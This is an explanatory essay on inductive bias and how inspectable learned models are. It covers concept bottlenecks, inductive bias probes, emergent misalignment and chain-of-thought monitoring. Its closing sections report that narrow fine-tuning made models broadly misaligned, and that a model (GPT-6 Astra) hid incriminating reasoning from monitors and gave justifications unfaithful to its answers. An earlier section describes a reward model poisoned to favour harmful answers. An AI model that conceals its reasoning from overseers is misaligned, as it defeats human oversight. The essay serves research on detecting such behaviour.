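The difficulty filter still helped when the teacher wrote the solutions. It can't have done so by selecting text that the model would have written anyway, so this is some evidence that difficulty matters apart from on-policy data. Training on the model's own solutions gave slightly lower averages than training on the teacher's, even though it requires a smaller change to the model. The differences between the methods are small. On one of the benchmarks, which covers school mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, GRPO and SFT on the teacher's solutions scored almost the same (42.1% and 42.2% for the smaller model).

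These scores measure how well the models learned new skills, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much of their earlier ability they kept. On-policy data can therefore be better for preserving old skills even if a teacher's solutions are better for adding new ones. A student can also learn through SFT what its teacher found through RL, as happened in the card game.

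## How far people can inspect what a learner has assumed

Researchers couldn't directly read the rules their fine-tuned models had learned, so they tested the models by changing the values of cards, renaming the moves in Sokoban and trying routes in new cities. One argument is that strong inductive biases make a learner easier to inspect, because designers write down the restrictions they impose, where other people can read them, and a strong restriction leaves few rules for training to choose from.

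An inspector can list the "and" learner's eight rules in advance and check which of them fit the data. If the learner weren't restricted to those eight, 32 rules would fit, and the inspector would also have to know how the learner ranks them.

A short list of possible rules helps people inspect a learner's assumptions only if they can understand the rules. Suppose a learner must choose one of eight frozen neural networks, each with a million weights. The designer can state this restriction in one sentence, and the choice takes only 3 bits to record. But an inspector can't tell from the chosen network's million weights what it will do with an unusual photograph.

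### Strong biases that nobody wrote down

The argument also assumes that someone has stated the bias. In the table below, a bias is strong if it greatly narrows the choice among rules that fit the training data.

| | Stated | Unstated |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | The "and" learner's list of eight rules | Gradient descent from zero in a linear model, which picks one of infinitely many perfect fits |
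| **Weak** | A learner that treats all 256 rules as equally likely | A tanh network with widely spread starting weights, whose preference for simple functions is too slight to help much |

In linear regression with many exact solutions, gradient descent started from zero approaches the solution with the smallest norm, even though nothing in the loss favours small weights. Researchers needed a proof before they could state this bias, but the proof did not change its strength. For deep networks, proofs cover far fewer cases, so much of their bias remains unstated.

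The learner that treats all 256 rules alike, by contrast, has a weak bias that is perfectly readable. Reading it doesn't help anyone predict the output for 111. The strength of a bias therefore doesn't determine how easily people can read it.

The assumptions a designer writes down can differ from those the trained learner follows. Convolutional networks are less translation equivariant in practice than their design suggests, and the penalty in invariant risk minimisation doesn't fully enforce the principle behind it. Inspecting a learner therefore requires checking whether the training procedure produces the stated assumption.

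### What labels, prediction tasks and rewards reveal

Each kind of training signal gives an inspector something different to read:

| Training signal | What people can read | What they still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The examples, their labels and the loss | Which feature the learner uses if several predict the label |
| Prediction task | The program that makes the targets | Which features the network uses to predict them |
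| Reward | The reward function, the discount and the observations | Which behaviour the learner has adopted to earn the reward |

An inspector can run some checks on labelled data before training. If the only examples are a red circle and a blue square, the inspector can see that the labels don't separate colour from shape. This works only for features that somebody has thought to record. Nobody would have counted the metal tokens in a set of X-rays, for example, without first suspecting that they mattered.

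In contrastive learning, the short list of image alterations shows which properties the designer treated as irrelevant. A language model's loss function is even shorter to write down, but most of what the model learns depends on the training text, which can be too long for a person to inspect. Reading a trillion words at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 23,000 years.

A reward function is often the easiest of the three to read, but reading it doesn't reveal the policy it will produce, as the CoinRun agents that ignored the coin showed. Demonstrations reveal a little more because they show the intended action in each training situation. However, a reinforcement learner produces a record of its behaviour as it trains, which an inspector can search for strange strategies.

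When the reward comes from a trained model, people can't read the reward either. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) fine-tuned a leading reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single domain, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. The model's preferences then reversed in seven other domains, and reading all 1,000 pairs would have revealed nothing about those domains. The reversal was more complete than when the same data was used to fine-tune the language model that the reward model was built from. Narrow fine-tuning on any data brought the internal representations of sound and harmful answers closer together, but only harmful data gave the harmful answers positive scores.

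### Models that people can read

Designers can avoid some of these problems by using only models whose rules people can follow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argued that a simple explanation of a complicated model must be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it. She also denied that interpretable models must be less accurate, because many models often fit the same data about equally well and some of them are likely to be simple.

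Her case is strongest for tables whose columns mean something to people, such as age or blood pressure. A single pixel in a photograph has no such meaning, so a short rule about pixels would be neither accurate nor informative.

*Concept bottleneck models* are meant to bring readable rules to such data. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes them as having two parts. The first predicts concepts that people have named and labelled, such as whether a bird has a red beak. The second predicts the final answer from those concepts alone. This is a strong restriction bias that the designer has stated in ordinary words. If the first part gets a concept wrong, a person can correct it and see how the answer changes.

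The restriction can cost accuracy, depending on the concepts. Suppose the task is to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the only concepts are "is a 3" and "is a 4". If all ten digits are equally common, these concepts settle the answer for 20% of the pictures. The other eight digits are evenly split between odd and even, so the model has to guess and gets half of them right. Its accuracy can't exceed

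0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

With a concept for each of the ten digits, there would be no such limit.

In practice, a model with two concepts can do much better than 60%. The first part usually outputs probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. It might give "is a 3" a probability of 0.04 for an 8 and 0.001 for a 1. The second part can learn that 0.04 means "even" and 0.001 means "odd", although neither digit is a 3. Researchers call this *information leakage*, and it makes the model harder to inspect. The 2022 paper describes an earlier experiment on odd and even digits in which a model with two uninformative concepts reached high accuracy, and notes that leakage occurs even with empty concepts.

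Leakage makes the concepts misleading. A person who sees that an 8 has a score of 0.04 for being a 3 may reasonably correct the score to 0. If the second part of the model uses that small number to tell that the digit is even, the correction can change a right answer into a wrong one.

Rounding every concept to yes or no removes this code but brings back the 60% limit. Concept embedding models instead represent each concept with several numbers to recover some of the lost accuracy. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the extra numbers tend to increase leakage, so these models may be less interpretable than the ones they were meant to improve. The paper argues that the choice of concepts sets a basic limit on the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

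Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two scores for leakage, one for unintended information about the final answer and one for information about one concept hidden in another. These scores at least let a designer check whether the named concepts are what the model uses.

### Learning in a language with known meaning

In *Target Languages (vs. Inductive Biases) for Learning to Act and Plan*, Geffner (2021) objects that researchers often leave inductive bias vague. He proposes that learners should express what they learn in a formal language whose meaning is fixed in advance. People could then read what was learned, and its meaning would explain why it works on new problems.

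One example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks and three pegs, there are 27 possible arrangements. The learner receives only a graph, with a point for each arrangement and a link between any two that are one move apart. The graph contains no information about disks or pegs. The learner then searches for the simplest set of action rules that would produce exactly this graph.

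From that single graph, the method finds one rule for moving a disk, with the conditions that must hold before the move and the effects of the move. The rule is provably correct for any number of disks and pegs. A network that had memorised the 27 arrangements would have learned nothing about a puzzle with four disks, which has 81.

Geffner says the language creates a "heavily biased hypothesis space". A few small integers describe this space, such as the number of action rules and the number of objects each rule mentions. The method therefore belongs in the "strong and stated" cell of the table, and the argument for legibility holds in this case.

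People still have to interpret the learned rule. The grammar of the language was known in advance, but the method produces symbols without names. The researchers had to work out what the symbols meant and name them afterwards. One symbol turned out to have two uses. When it is applied to two different objects, it means that one is on top of the other, but when it is applied twice to the same object, it means that nothing is on top of that object.

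A learner can also express policies this way. To clear everything off a block x, two rules are enough:

- If the hand is empty and there are blocks above x, pick up one of them.
- If the hand is holding a block, put it somewhere that isn't above x.

These rules work for any number of blocks. Geffner wrote this policy by hand, but he describes a method that learns similar policies from small examples by choosing the simplest set of features sufficient to solve them all.

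A language like this wouldn't necessarily have prevented the mistake in CoinRun, because the learner would still have picked whichever of "move right" and "move towards the coin" was simpler to express. But someone who read "move right" in the learned policy would have noticed the problem before the agent was tested with the coin in a different place.

The main limitation is that the Hanoi learner received a clean graph of states, whereas a robot receives camera images. Geffner acknowledges that finding the right state variables in raw data is an obstacle, but considers it a solvable technical problem. He also suggests using neural networks to search for the rules, which could help with larger problems as long as the output stays in the readable language.

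### Testing a network by making its cues disagree

Most networks in use have no readable rules, so people have to infer what the networks have assumed. One way is to look at internal features, as Shi and colleagues did for SFT and RL, but someone still has to work out what each feature does. Another is to find two cues that always agree in the training data, make inputs where they disagree, and see which cue the network follows. The elephant-skinned cat, the misplaced coin and the red square are tests of this kind.

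Such tests need no access to the weights, and they can expose an assumption that ordinary test scores don't reveal. But they compare only the cues the experimenter thought of. A network that calls a red square a circle may be using colour or brightness, since the red and blue pictures differ in both. The way the images are made also affects the results, as the dispute over texture bias showed.

### The inductive bias probe

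A different test looks at how a model learns new tasks. In Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the question is whether a pretrained model has learned the structure behind its data, which the paper calls a *world model*. If it has, it should use that structure when it extrapolates from a few new examples. The test, called an *inductive bias probe*, works as follows:

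1. The inspector proposes a set of states and a rule that assigns every input to one of them.
2. A program makes many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state. In the simplest case, it flips a coin to label each state 0 or 1.
3. The inspector fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on each dataset.
4. All the copies predict outputs for the same set of new inputs.
5. The inspector checks whether inputs in the same state get the same prediction, and whether inputs in different states often get different ones.

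If a counter starts at position 1 and moves left or right along a line, "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. A model that has learned to track position should therefore give the two sequences matching outputs in every dataset, whether a coin flip set the output for that position to 0 or 1.

Both checks in the last step are necessary, because a model that always predicts 0 gives the same output for inputs in the same state but also for inputs in different states. Vafa and colleagues scored each check separately, with 1 for perfect performance and 0 for an uninformative model. They used 100 datasets of 100 examples each, and compared models pretrained on next-step prediction with untrained models of the same design. The table gives the results for two architectures, including the LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time.

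| Model | Line: same position | Line: different positions | Othello: same board | Othello: different boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

On a line with five positions, the pretrained models output only legal moves, but the transformer had a much weaker bias towards tracking position than the LSTM did. In the board game Othello, about 90% of the transformer's moves were legal, but pretraining made it worse at distinguishing boards.

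The Othello result probably arises because two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, so a model trained to predict moves gains little by distinguishing them. Vafa and colleagues found that the models' predictions were more similar for boards with the same legal moves than for boards with different ones. When they fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. People could therefore partly guess from the prediction task what information the model would keep, but they needed a probe to confirm it.

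Models that scored higher on the probe were also better at learning new tasks that depend on the board, such as judging which player has more pieces.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

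In Newtonian mechanics, the future of such a system depends on its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The probe fine-tuned copies of the model on small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of these quantities. The copies often made similar predictions for systems in very different states and different predictions for systems in similar states, so the model wasn't extrapolating from the Newtonian state.

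The researchers then tested gravity directly. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They fine-tuned the model to predict forces and used *symbolic regression*, a program that searches for a formula, to describe its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance at all. A comparison model that received the true state led to the correct law every time.

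A planet ten times as heavy would follow nearly the same orbit, so the model could hardly be expected to infer a planet's mass from its orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do depend on both masses. Its predictions led to another wrong formula, m₁/eʳ.

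Symbolic regression always returns some formula, even if the predictions don't follow any simple law, so the strange formulas are only weak evidence that the model had five inconsistent laws of gravity. The results are still good evidence that it had no consistent one.

Lemos and colleagues had more success with a stronger bias. In a 2023 study cited by Vafa and colleagues, they built Newton's laws of motion into a graph neural network, trained it on orbital data, and then recovered the law of gravitation from it. In this case, a strong and stated bias made the result easier to read, which is consistent with the argument.

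The probe's main limitation is that an inspector has to propose a world model first. A low score means the model's bias doesn't match the proposal, but it doesn't identify the bias the model does have. The explanation in terms of legal moves came from a separate guess, which the researchers then had to test.

### Why narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also reveal an assumption that nobody knew a language model had. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code starts to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The effect largely disappears if the training data present the same code as material for a security course, so someone who inspected only the code would miss the context that causes the difference.

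Training on bad medical advice can have a similar effect. The examples fit two rules equally well: "give bad advice about medicine" and "give bad advice about everything". Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied such models by training very small sets of added weights, and found that different misaligned models converged on similar internal representations of misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, the group investigated why models learn the broad rule. A model could learn the narrow rule if a KL penalty discouraged changes to its behaviour on other subjects, but the broad solution reached a lower loss for its size and was less sensitive to small disturbances.

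A linear model shows how this can happen. Let the tendency to give bad advice be

3g + nm,

where m is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others. The weight g controls bad advice in general and n controls bad medical advice. The factor of 3 assumes that pretraining has already produced a prominent feature for bad advice in general. If all the training questions are medical and the target is 1, any weights with 3g + n = 1 fit perfectly:

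| Solution | g | n | Squared length | Bad advice on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Found by gradient descent from zero | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Gradient descent finds the mostly broad solution because that solution needs smaller weights. A penalty for changing the answers on other subjects would push g back towards zero, which is roughly what the KL penalty did.

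Some evidence suggests that real models contain such a feature before fine-tuning. The persona study found a small set of internal directions that four unrelated kinds of harmful data had in common. Removing these directions from the model's internal signals during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing them from the weight updates instead left the rate almost unchanged, at 26.6%. Adding them to a model with no harmful training produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases.

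Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' internal signals on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning. From these signals, they could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules to find a solution that fit the training data as well but did less damage elsewhere, and didn't find a convincing one. Their results suggest that an inspector could learn something about this bias without first producing a misaligned model.

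Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on minor properties of the training data. At first, a few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely an effect of answer length. With the lengths evened out, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. The paper also found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment, which fits poorly with the persona study.

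The effect is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured effect changed substantially when different judges scored the same answers. It also warns that a general loss of ability can look like misalignment, and says the cause of the broad generalisation is still contested. The experiments support the claim that pretraining influences how a model generalises from narrow data more strongly than they support any particular mechanism.

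### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A person or a second model can search this text for signs of misbehaviour, even when the reward depends only on the final answer. The first model's *monitorability* is how well this works. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

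OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could better control its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, though OpenAI saw no evidence that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

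OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a kind of test in which experimenters add a hint to a task and check whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought that the hint affected the answer. Most of Astra's decline in monitorability came from shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when the chains were longer, but not everywhere. In a test with health questions, a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but the written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

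A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers mentioned the hint more often, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

OpenAI measured how well models can control their chain of thought by giving them odd instructions about it, such as alternating between capital and small letters. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer, so the written text clearly didn't produce that answer.

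Training on outcomes may cause a model's written reasoning to drift away from whatever produces its answer. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the reasoning doesn't have to be complete or honest to earn it. Consistent with this, Astra's control over its chain of thought increased especially during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models.

Training on outcomes can't by itself explain why Astra is harder to monitor than OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, because OpenAI trained those with reinforcement learning too. The amount of training or the details of the reward may matter, or the model may have become more capable. OpenAI found that control over the chain of thought rose with the ability to solve tasks without writing any reasoning. A model that can solve more tasks this way has less need to write out its reasoning, whatever the reward.

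Astra's architecture is another possible cause of the decline in monitorability. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass signals through the same layers several times and can therefore do more computation before writing each word. The safety experts it quoted were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the model's increased control over its chain of thought, but that is only part of the decline, and outsiders can't check the claim.

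OpenAI is also fairly confident that its training didn't directly reward or punish what the model wrote in its chain of thought to any significant degree. If training rewarded readable reasoning, a model could earn the reward by writing reasoning that looks good to the grader, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. OpenAI says it is looking for training methods that make models easier to monitor without giving them this incentive, and for ways to monitor their internal signals instead.
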